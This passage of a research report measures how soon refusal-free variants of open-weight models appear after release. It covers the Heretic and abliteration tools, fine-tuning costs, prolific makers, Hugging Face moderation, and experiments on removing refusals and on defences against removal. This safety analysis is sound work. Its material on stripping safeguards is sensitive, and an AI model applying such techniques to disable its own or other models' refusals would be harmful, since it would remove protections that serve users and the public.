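| gpt-oss-20b | August and September 2025 | Daily scans, with the weekly history for August |
| Gemma 4, Qwen3.8-27B and the large models of 2026 | April 2026 onwards | Daily scans |

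In principle, data exist for all eight small and medium models, but with some gaps. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected the figures, so deleted variants are missing. The later version also leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Because the figures are weekly, they can show when a variant crossed a threshold only to within a week.

The weekly history counts at most one download per user per model per day, while the public figures appear to be less strict. A variant from 2026 could reach 10,000 downloads sooner than an equally popular one from 2023 because repeat downloads count. The two sources overlap for a few weeks in the summer of 2025, which should be enough to estimate the difference and correct for it.

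### Quantised copies and easy installation

Counting only downloads of the original upload understates use, because many people run a compressed (quantised) copy from another account. 10a Labs found 8,164 quantised copies of 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, or 2.4 per original. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each, compared with fewer than two for the remaining originals.

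Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and one of them, mradermacher, made 36%. That account takes requests from users and has had about 3,000 discussions about them, so a new variant may get a compressed copy because someone asked for one. Because so few accounts make most of the copies, the wide-use lag could depend on a few people's spare time.

The number of people who use the copies is less clear. In Sokhansanj's data, quantised (compressed) repositories made up 47.5% of the total but had only 10.1% of the downloads, and Sokhansanj concludes that they are infrastructure rather than a sign of actual use. I doubt the 10.1% figure. It amounts to about 4.3 million downloads, but a single account, mradermacher, had more than 9.2 million in the same data, and 10a Labs describe that account as mainly a distributor of compressed copies. Sokhansanj identified quantised models by their names and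 tags and treated repositories without such tags as uncompressed, so the method probably missed many popular copies.

Hugging Face download counts also leave out people who get their models through Ollama. Of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin series, which Ollama offers by default, is used in 30% of the applications.

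The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, which 10a Labs links to Ollama making installation easier. Heretic can't have been the original cause, because the surge in uploads it caused came several months later. The timing is weaker evidence that Ollama was the cause, because AI coding tools were also improving in 2025 and could have increased the number of small applications of every kind. Comparing these applications with ones built on ordinary open-weight models would help separate the effect of Ollama from that of coding tools.

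Quantisation has rarely delayed the wide use of a popular small model. The first known variants of WizardLM-7B, Llama 2 and Llama 3 each had a quantised copy within three days. Faster quantisation could have saved little time, so if the wide-use lag for such models has become much shorter since 2023, easier installation or a larger audience is the more likely reason.

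## Hub-wide counts, new tools and the size of the community

The number of refusal-free variants on Hugging Face has grown greatly since 2023. Whether this shows that people now strip new models sooner depends on what researchers counted, and on whether the growth came before or after the lag between release and first variant became short.

### What the censuses counted

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives monthly counts of new uncensored models going back to 2023. Hugging Face hosted more than 700,000 language models at the time of the study, which collected 17,104 likely candidates and classed 11,598 of them as uncensored. The number of new uncensored models rose 21-fold, from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

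10a Labs found 3,471 original stripped variants in a collection that runs from January 2024 to early March 2026. In May 2026 WYSU reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker puts the number of models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic at more than 6,500 for July 2026.

Much of the difference between the counts comes from copies. The 10a Labs total rises from 3,471 to 12,360 when it includes 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also counts compressed copies and merges, so its figure of 872 for March 2025 isn't comparable to the roughly 89 originals a month that 10a Labs found in 2024 and most of 2025. A closer match is 10a Labs' count of all uploads, which peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026.

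Even on that wider basis, the two studies reach similar monthly numbers about a year apart, so they must also define "uncensored" differently. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* includes any model that lacks effective safeguards, whether or not somebody removed them. Its most downloaded entry, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model. The list also includes older base models such as gpt-j-6b. These base models had no safety training to remove.

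The study's method makes such entries likely. Its software classes a model as uncensored partly on the basis of the models and datasets used to make it. This helps to find variants with uninformative names, but it also groups models whose refusals were removed with ones that never refused. In a test of sampled models, those classed as uncensored answered 69% of harmful requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for those classed as censored. The label is therefore some evidence of how a model behaves, but little evidence that anyone removed its refusals. The dates also need care, because the study puts the first 36 uncensored models on 2 March 2022, the day Hugging Face began storing creation dates.

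The figures from WYSU look like running totals, which exaggerate changes in the rate of production. If the 600 models of 2024 had accumulated in the eight months between the first public description of abliteration and the end of that year, makers would have added about 75 a month in that period and about 320 a month from January 2025 to May 2026. The monthly rate would have risen about fourfold, while the total rose tenfold. Some of the rise in the rate would reflect makers switching from fine-tuning to abliteration.

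### Why more variants need not mean a shorter wait

None of these counts measures how long the first refusal-free variant of each model took to appear. Monthly output includes every later variant as well, and it depends on how many models there are to strip of refusals.

The number of refusal-free variants can rise without the first one arriving any sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release ten popular models in a month and each gets nine variants, the first after one day. Two years later, they release forty popular models in a month, with the same number of variants per model and the same delay. The total has risen from 90 variants to 360, but the wait is still one day. The total would also rise if people went back to models from previous years, or if fifty more people removed refusals from a model that already had a good variant.

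A growing community can shorten the lag if the additional makers start work on release day, but for famous small models the lag was already down to a day or two by July 2023. A count of the variants each new model gets in its first week would be more useful here, provided it included models that get none.

### Before and after Heretic

Makers adopted Heretic suddenly enough to allow a before-and-after comparison. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November. Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

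The jump from zero to 132 models shows only that people adopted Heretic. Those 132 were 55.5% of November's originals, so makers must have published about 238 originals that month, including about 106 made by other methods. That is slightly above the earlier average of 89, so Heretic seems to have added to the output of the older methods instead of replacing it.

In the first quarter of 2026, Heretic's share was 54%. If it was about the same throughout the period after release, Heretic produced roughly 183 of the 338 originals a month and other methods produced 155. Heretic models would then make up 73% of the increase, and the remaining 27% would need another explanation. Some of the remainder may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of all originals in the collection carry no sign of the technique and another 17% are identifiable only as abliterated. On the other hand, part of the apparent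 growth could come from better labelling, because a keyword search easily finds models named after the program.

The baseline is a bigger weakness because it is an average over 22 months, which hides any growth during that period. If output had already reached 150 a month by October 2025, the later rate of 338 would be only a little more than double.

The number of makers rose from about 640 to over 1,055. This is a running total of everyone who has published an original, so it can only rise, and it counts people with several accounts more than once. The rate of new makers is a fairer measure. It roughly tripled, from about 29 a month before Heretic to about 92 a month after it.

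Heretic's users were also more likely to publish more than one model. Of these users, 48.7% published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who used fine-tuning methods. The true difference may be larger, because some Heretic users had been active for only a few weeks when data collection ended and had little time to publish a second model.

10a Labs attributes the growth to a lower skill requirement. It says that removing a model's refusals used to take a working knowledge of the model's internals, and that Heretic reduced the job to a single command. This somewhat exaggerates the old barrier, since georgesung fine-tuned an uncensored Llama 2 within two days of its release with only one earlier project as practice. But automation seems to have increased the number of models one person can handle. A Heretic user called MuXodious published variants from 72 model families in 79 days.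 One such person could be the reason an obscure model gets a variant soon after release rather than never.

### Other causes of the surge

Makers also had new models to work on. Lambert and Brand report that monthly downloads of Qwen models rose from 87.5 million in December 2025 to 153.6 million in February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. That release probably led to more refusal-free variants in early 2026, but it came too late to explain the jump in November.

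The whole hub was growing at the same time. Total downloads of the leading open models that Lambert and Brand track rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. If the number of people altering models had also grown sixfold, that alone could account for the nearly fourfold rise in stripped variants. But downloads are a poor guide to uploads, and growth spread over a year would not normally produce a jump in the month when people began using a new program. The monthly number of ordinary fine-tunes would be a better control. If it had also nearly quadrupled after October 2025, Heretic would explain little of the rise in stripped variants.

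AI coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, were also improving. They could have helped people who didn't know how to write the code for abliteration, but they can also operate Heretic, so their effect is hard to separate from Heretic's. If agents alone had been enough to cause the November jump, output from the older methods should have jumped too, but it was only slightly above its long-run average. An effect of coding agents is more plausible in the later rise of those methods, to perhaps 155 a month.

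Heretic remains the best explanation for when uploads surged, but that does not mean it also shortened the wait for a first variant.

### Which came first

A tool can't have caused short lags that came before it. The table compares the main candidate tools with the small and medium models whose first variants appeared within a day or two.

| Development | When | Short lags that came earlier |
|---|---|---|
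| Cleaned conversations and a shared recipe for fine-tuning | Spring 2023 | None found |
| Abliteration | Late April 2024 | Llama 2 (1 or 2 days) |
| Sixfold growth in tracked downloads | March 2025 to March 2026 | Llama 2; Llama 3.1 (1 day) |
| Heretic | Late 2025 | Llama 2; Llama 3.1; gpt-oss-20b (probably 1 day) |

Abliteration can't have caused the short lag for Llama 2, which was released nine months before the method became public. Heretic can't have caused the short lags for Llama 2, Llama 3.1 or gpt-oss-20b. The recent growth in downloads came too late to explain the short lags for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, although Hugging Face was presumably already growing before March 2025.

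The data and recipe of spring 2023 came at the right time to explain Llama 2's quick variant, and georgesung is known to have used the data. That doesn't prove they were enough, because Llama 2 was a far bigger release than Vicuna or WizardLM and may have got a variant quickly partly because many more people wanted one.

The lag was already short before later tools appeared, but those tools may have kept it short. Makers of refusal-free variants probably avoided the refusals of Llama 2's chat model by fine-tuning the base model instead. They can't do that when a developer publishes only a chat model, but abliteration gives them a quick alternative. Without it, the lags of 2024 to 2026 might have been longer than those of July 2023.

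Heretic may also have shortened the lag by a matter of hours, which the dates can't show. If 3.8 times as many people started on release day and the wait fell in proportion, a 24-hour lag would drop to a little over six hours.

For very large models, the order of events gives no answer, because the closely dated first variants all appeared after Heretic's release.

### A model that makers left alone

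When few people want a refusal-free variant of a model, one may not appear for a long time. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-32B in March 2025. Young used it and nine other models in a study of refusal removal, and searched for public abliterated copies of all ten in November 2026. The search found third-party copies of every model except OLMo-2-32B, which had been out for about 20 months. It could have missed a fine-tuned variant or one with an unusual name.

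Difficulty does not explain the gap. One of Young's edits cut the model's refusals from 83% to 3.6% of the 972 harmful requests in the study. The model's size is also an unlikely explanation, because other people had published copies of Qwen2.5-32B with refusals removed, and that model needs about the same hardware. A tool for the job was available too, since Heretic had been out for around a year.

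Low demand is the most plausible reason left. OLMo differs from other models mainly in that its developer also publishes the training data, which is valuable to researchers but of little use to someone who just wants a chatbot that doesn't refuse. That person could download a refusal-free Qwen of the same size instead.

The newer Olmo-3.1-32B, whose repository dates from December 2025, did have a third-party variant by November 2026. It came out after Heretic, so refusals may now be easy enough to remove that even weak demand leads to a variant. But two models are too few to tell, and the newer one may just have been more popular.

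Young has since published stripped versions of OLMo-2-32B, so the model's lag is about 20 months unless an earlier variant turns up. Adding it to the eight small and medium models dated earlier in this report would raise their mean lag from about 4 days to about 70, while the median would stay at one day. A sample of famous releases leaves out cases like this, and a developer can't infer from how quickly people strip Llama or Qwen that every open-weight model will lose its refusals within days.

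### A few prolific makers

According to 10a Labs, 61% of makers published only one original, and together they account for less than a fifth of the total. The 22 most productive makers, about 2% of the group, published 31% of all originals, or around 49 each.

The most productive makers probably have much more influence on the lag than the hundreds who publish once. They already have the hardware and code and do this work regularly, whereas someone who removes refusals from one model out of curiosity is unlikely to be ready on the day of a major release. For example, the account huihui-ai probably published its gpt-oss-20b variant one day after the model's release and its Qwen3.8-27B variant within three days. Several hundred newcomers could therefore join without shortening the lag, and it could lengthen if a few established makers stopped.

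It also matters which models the makers prefer. Chinese models are the basis for 61% of huihui-ai's originals, while 83% of MuXodious's work uses Western ones. 10a Labs thinks makers choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used and have no particular preference for Chinese models.

General popularity seems to be only part of the explanation, though. In Lambert and Brand's data, models built on Chinese releases made up 70% of all new derivatives by February 2026. Among the stripped models and their copies that 10a Labs collected, the Chinese share had stayed between 43% and 51% since mid-2025. The two studies use different inclusion rules, which could explain some of the gap. Still, people who want a refusal-free model apparently keep using Western releases more than other fine-tuners do. One reason could be how much the original model refuses, since there is little point in stripping a model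 that already answers most requests.

Demand is also higher for models that people can run at home. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs collection. The two-day limit for Kimi K3 shows that a huge model can still get a refusal-free variant quickly if it is famous enough.

### Hub rules, licences and removals

Hugging Face could slow the release of refusal-free variants, since it hosts most of those whose dates are known. Stokel-Walker reports that its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A refusal-free variant doesn't automatically break this rule, because removing a model's refusals is different from designing it for attacks. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

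The policy gives Hugging Face a good deal of discretion. In the copy kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to platforms' terms, clear violations are "subject to immediate action". Another clause lets the company restrict material case by case, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause doesn't define the criteria or the process.

Enforcement appears rare and uneven. The stripped GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in early October had "offensive cyber" in its name. When Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same maker still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted some conditions. A different maker's variant was also still available, although its page described it as built for offensive cybersecurity and its creators claimed to have tested it on ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed only one of them.

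*Consiglieres in the Shadow* makes moderation look more active than this because it counts a content label as a policy violation. The study states that Hugging Face had flagged 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models (16.5%) as violating its policy, but the flag is the "Not For All Audiences" tag. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the tag as a label that helps people avoid violent or sexual content they didn't ask for. The tag goes in the model's description file, and the model stays online. The same newsletter mentions a separate feature for reporting content that may break the rules, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow* itself notes that the company acts on stripped models only after such reports.

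Removing a variant after publication can't lengthen the actual time between a model's release and its first refusal-free upload. The first refusal-free GLM-5.3 variant was online by 29 August, about five weeks before Hugging Face removed the variant marketed for cyberattacks. A removal can reduce later use, but only to a limited extent when copies exist elsewhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found a third of its uncensored models on at least one of five other platforms, and WYSU reports that Weidmann is preparing to keep Heretic available if hubs begin removing abliterated models.

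A restrictive licence or the prospect of removal might discourage some people from uploading. Young withheld five stripped versions of Gemma-2-27B because Google's terms for that model forbid attempts to get around its safety filters, though other people had already published theirs. Google released Gemma 4 under the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which allows altered copies, so careful makers have one less reason to hesitate. The change probably made little difference to how soon the first variant appeared, because less careful makers had ignored the old terms anyway.

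Hugging Face could lengthen the lag directly only by checking models before they become public. Searching for words such as "abliterated" would take little computing power, but it would have missed the earliest known variant of Kimi K3. Testing each upload's behavior would catch more variants, but Hugging Face would have to run every model, including some that need more than a terabyte of memory.

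## Experiments on how hard removal has become

The time between a model's release and its first refusal-free variant includes both the wait before someone starts and the work of removing the refusals. Experiments can time the removal alone. They can also show whether newer models keep more of their refusals after the same amount of work, which upload dates cannot show.

### Computing time

The best-known estimate comes from *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), a paper from the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research. It puts the computing time for removal on a single graphics card at hundreds of hours in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2024 figure comes from experiments in which standard fine-tuning removed refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes on one A100 data-centre card, for less than 50 cents, and from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. On a free online service,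 the 8B model took half an hour.

The earlier figures are much rougher. The 2022 figure is extrapolated from Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford project that used 24 card-hours to teach LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. Volkov scaled this up to the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scores about as well as Llama 3 8B on a knowledge test, and got about 223 hours. So a factor of nine in the fall comes from models getting smaller for the same ability. For models of similar size, the time fell from 24 hours to five minutes, almost 300-fold. But Alpaca wasn't removing refusals, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. The 2023 figure is based on an earlier Palisade experiment and private communication, though it fits the 19 hours that georgesung's training took in July 2023.

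The early reductions in computing time could have shortened the lag considerably. On one card, cutting the job from 223 hours to 20 could take over a week off the wait. Cutting it from 20 hours to five minutes saves less than a day, and any further reduction can save at most five minutes. Someone with eight cards could in principle have done the 223 hours of work in 28 hours, so even the early reductions mattered mainly to people with little hardware.

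Computing can be a very small part of the wait, as with Llama 3 70B. Volkov notes that 20 days passed before a high-quality variant with refusals removed was public, and 45 minutes of computing is about 0.2% of that time. The first upload took less than 20 days, since a 70-billion-parameter version of Dolphin was available after six days, but 45 minutes is still less than 1% of six days.

In a study from November 2026, Young edited models of 22 to 32 billion parameters on one H200, a newer data-centre card. The median time was 18 minutes for one class of method and 81 minutes for another, including an automated search for a good edit. Comparing these times with Volkov's can't establish whether removal has become faster since 2024, because the models, card and tasks all differ. But if every maker had to switch from the faster class to the slower one for a new model, the lag would grow by only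 about an hour.

For the largest models, the nearest figure comes from *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), which edited and tested 24 models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, in about 600 GPU-hours on a machine with eight H200s. That averages 25 GPU-hours per model, or roughly three hours on the full machine. Kimi K2 presumably took longer than average, but the whole project would have taken little more than three days.

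### Five pairs of older and newer models

Removal may have become less successful even if it takes only minutes. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, reported that older models usually lose their refusals easily, while the original kind of abliteration often fails on the latest ones. He had just written an alternative, so he stood to benefit somewhat if the original kind looked outdated. Young independently tested the claim on five pairs of models, each made up of an older and a newer release from the same developer.

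Every model got the same number of attempts with each method. Under a fixed rule, the chosen edit was the one that left the fewest refusals without changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts by more than a set amount. Young tested the chosen version on the 972 held-out harmful requests and used WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise refusals, to classify the answers.

Direction-based edits, like the original abliteration, suppress an estimated refusal pattern. What I call fitted edits assume no such pattern and adjust the weights until the model processes harmful requests more like harmless ones. The study used at least three direction-based methods on each model and one fitted method.

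The table shows how many percentage points more the newer model refused than the older one.

| Pair | Months apart | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the fitted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 23 | +13 | +11 | +34 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 22 | +1 | +5 | −26 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | 9 | +1 | +37 | −3 |
| Mistral Small (2024) and Mistral Small 3.2 | 9 | +18 | −1 | −1 |
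| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | 17 | +16 | +17 | +14 |

Newer releases showed no general trend towards resisting removal. From the older to the newer model in each pair, the change in refusal remaining after direction-based edits ranged from a 1-point drop to a 37-point rise. After the fitted edit, it ranged from a 26-point drop to a 34-point rise. The largest rise under direction-based edits was in a pair released only nine months apart. The newer Gemma model, released 22 months after the older one, kept more refusal under one type of edit and less under the other.

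The newer Qwen and Mistral models refused more even before editing, which explains some of the increases, so retained refusal (the share of the original model's refusals that survive editing) is a fairer measure. After direction-based edits, retained refusal rose by 43 points in the OLMo pair and by about 14 in the small Qwen pair, and changed by less than 7 points in the other three. Only the OLMo rise was clearly larger than chance variation.

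### How far to trust the differences

Young ran each method only once on each of the eight larger models, although the search is partly random. On the two small models, a second run changed the refusal rate by a median of 9 points and by as much as 25. It also erased the newer small model's 14-point increase under the fitted edit. If results for the larger models vary as much, chance could have created or hidden most of the differences in the table. Only OLMo's 37-point increase exceeded both of Young's estimates of this variation.

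The results also depended on the test requests. Of the 972 requests, 200 ask for malicious code and come from a collection that Young compiled, and the other 772 come from public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on the malicious-code requests, but 7 points lower on the public sets. A tester using only the public sets would have concluded that Gemma's refusals had become slightly easier to remove.

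Nobody has checked WildGuard against human readers on edited models. The Allen Institute for AI developed both WildGuard and OLMo, and the training data for both OLMo models include about 50,000 prompts from WildGuard's data set. A second automatic judge put the OLMo increase at 32 points instead of 37, so the finding doesn't depend on WildGuard alone, though both judges could make the same mistakes.

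Young measured how much refusal remained after a fixed amount of searching. This is the study's most important limit for a question about published variants, because a maker can search for longer or accept more damage to the model. Young also tested eight public variants, and four of them refused less than any of the study's own edits of the same model, with little change in average ability. One of the four was a variant of Olmo-3.1-32B, the newer model in the one pair with a clear increase. It refused only 0.7% of the requests, while the best of Young's edits of that model refused 10.8%.

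### Safety training, architecture and the method's fit

A newer model might keep more refusals after an edit because its safety training is better, because its architecture blunts the edit, or because the method suits that model badly. The OLMo pair helps narrow this down, because the two unedited models refuse almost equally often (83% and 84%). Direction-based edits left far more refusal on the newer model, but the fitted edit left slightly less. If refusal had become harder to remove by any means, both kinds of edit should have left more of it on the newer model, so at least part of the resistance must come from how direction-based edits fit that model.

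Safety training may still have caused that poor fit. Young cites an experiment on a much smaller OLMo model in which training on more varied refusal openings made direction-based edits less effective. The study did not check whether this happened in Olmo-3.1-32B.

Young could test one architectural explanation. Gemma and OLMo models rescale some signals after they leave the edited weights, which lets part of the suppressed pattern back in. When Young corrected one removal method for this rescaling, refusal fell by 20 points on the newer Gemma and 4 on the older, and by 7.5 points on the newer OLMo and 3 on the older. The rescaling had therefore protected the newer models more. It explains little of the OLMo result, though, since the gap between the two OLMo models under that method shrank only from 61 points to 57. On the newer Gemma, the correction also cut average ability by 21 points.

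Hadetskyi and colleagues reach a more definite conclusion. They applied one fixed direction-based method to all 24 of their models and found that the type of safety training best predicted resistance to removal, architecture predicted it less well, and size did not predict it. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wants models to help with authorised hacking, and they were trying to remove refusals about cybersecurity while keeping other refusals.

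The paper's sample can't isolate the effect of safety training, because nearly every training type belongs to a single developer. All the models with Alibaba's type are Qwen models, for example, and all those with Google's are Gemma models. Anything else the developer does differently, such as its choice of training data, could produce the same pattern. Results also vary widely within a training type. The edit reduced refusals by up to 39 points on Qwen3-8B but by only 1 point on Qwen3-14B, although the paper lists the same kind of safety training for both.

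The two studies also got different results for Mistral Small. Its refusals fell by less than 1 point in the Cracken experiment, but every method in Young's study cut those of a closely related version from 74% to below 30%. Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusals from models that resisted theirs, though those tools also remove refusals on other subjects. "Resistant" in their study therefore describes a model's response to one narrow edit, and is weak evidence of how soon a refusal-free variant would appear on a public hub.

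### Defences built to resist removal

Researchers have also tried to make refusals harder to remove, usually by giving an existing chat model extra training. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared seven such defences, including their own, against five attacks on eight models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their score rewards a model for refusing harmful requests after an attack, answering harmless ones coherently and keeping its general knowledge. Models with their defence averaged 0.80, and undefended models averaged 0.47. Each of the other six defences scored lower than no defence on at least one model.

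Some defences looked safe only because they had damaged the model. One brought harmful answers close to zero on a small Llama but also made it refuse 86% of harmless requests. Counting only harmful answers would have ranked it above defences that left the model usable.

Brugere and colleagues designed both the top-scoring defence and the score, so the result needs outside confirmation. They did not test fine-tuning, or an attacker who optimises the edit against the defended model. They say the defence makes certain attacks harder but does not rule out a successful attack.

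Simpler attacks have undone two earlier defences designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defences against attacks that need no training. The share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. These figures overstate how many requests a single published variant would answer, because the main tests tried many edits and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. A defence that Kuo and colleagues added reduced the attacks' success by 10% to 20%, but the models still answered many requests.

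*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that plants a false signal to mislead direction-based edits. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the success rate of a standard attack from 85% to 1.8%, and Heretic's from 89% to 18%. When the attacker adapted to the defence, the success rate rose to as much as 65%. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single card, so a developer could easily add the defence to every release. But the study excludes attackers who fine-tune the model.

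That is a serious omission, because fine-tuning is an old and cheap way to make a refusal-free variant. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* likewise says that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current tamper-resistant training. If a defence stopped only abliteration, makers would probably return to fine-tuning.

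Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* (2026) assumes that somebody will remove a model's refusals, so instead of trying to preserve them, it makes most of the stripped model's answers to hazardous questions false. Like filtered training data, this defence would make a stripped variant less useful for harm without lengthening the first-upload lag. It would also not lengthen the working lag if a tester measured that lag only by counting refusals.

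### A longer lag or a worse first variant

Resistance lengthens the first-upload lag only if makers hold back variants that don't work well. Some do, such as the person who failed to remove refusals from Kimi K2.5 and published notes but no weights. But a maker who wants to be first, or who tests on a few easy requests, may upload a model that still refuses half of what it is asked. The first-upload lag then stays the same, while the resistance raises residual refusal in the first variant and perhaps lengthens the working lag.

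The newer models in Young's study fit this second pattern better. Qwen3.8-27B kept more refusal than its predecessor under both classes of method, and Gemma 4 kept more than its predecessor under one of them. Any resistance these models have didn't noticeably delay the first upload of a stripped variant. Gemma 4 probably had one on release day, and Qwen3.8-27B had one a day after release.

The working lag also seems to have been short for Qwen3.8-27B. Young tested two public variants, one of which refused 1.4% of the 972 requests, compared with 90% for the original. From Young's description, this appears to be the variant that Featherless dates to 16 August 2026, two days after the model's release. If its files have not changed since, the working lag was at most two days, although none of Young's own edits of the model reduced refusal below 14%.

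At 81 minutes per search, one card can complete about 124 searches in a week. If one search in ten produced a working variant, a maker would need 13.5 hours on average. For failed searches alone to raise the average wait to more than a week, the success rate would have to fall below 1 in 124, or below about 1 in 1,240 if ten makers were trying independently.

This assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success, which is wrong if no available method works on the model. Variant makers would then have to wait for someone to invent a new method or adapt an old one, as they did for abliterated copies of Llama 3, and that could take weeks regardless of computing time. But a fine-tuned Llama 3 variant came out after five days. To lengthen the lag substantially, a developer would therefore have to block fine-tuning as well as abliteration, and also either withhold the base model or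 make it of little use to variant makers.
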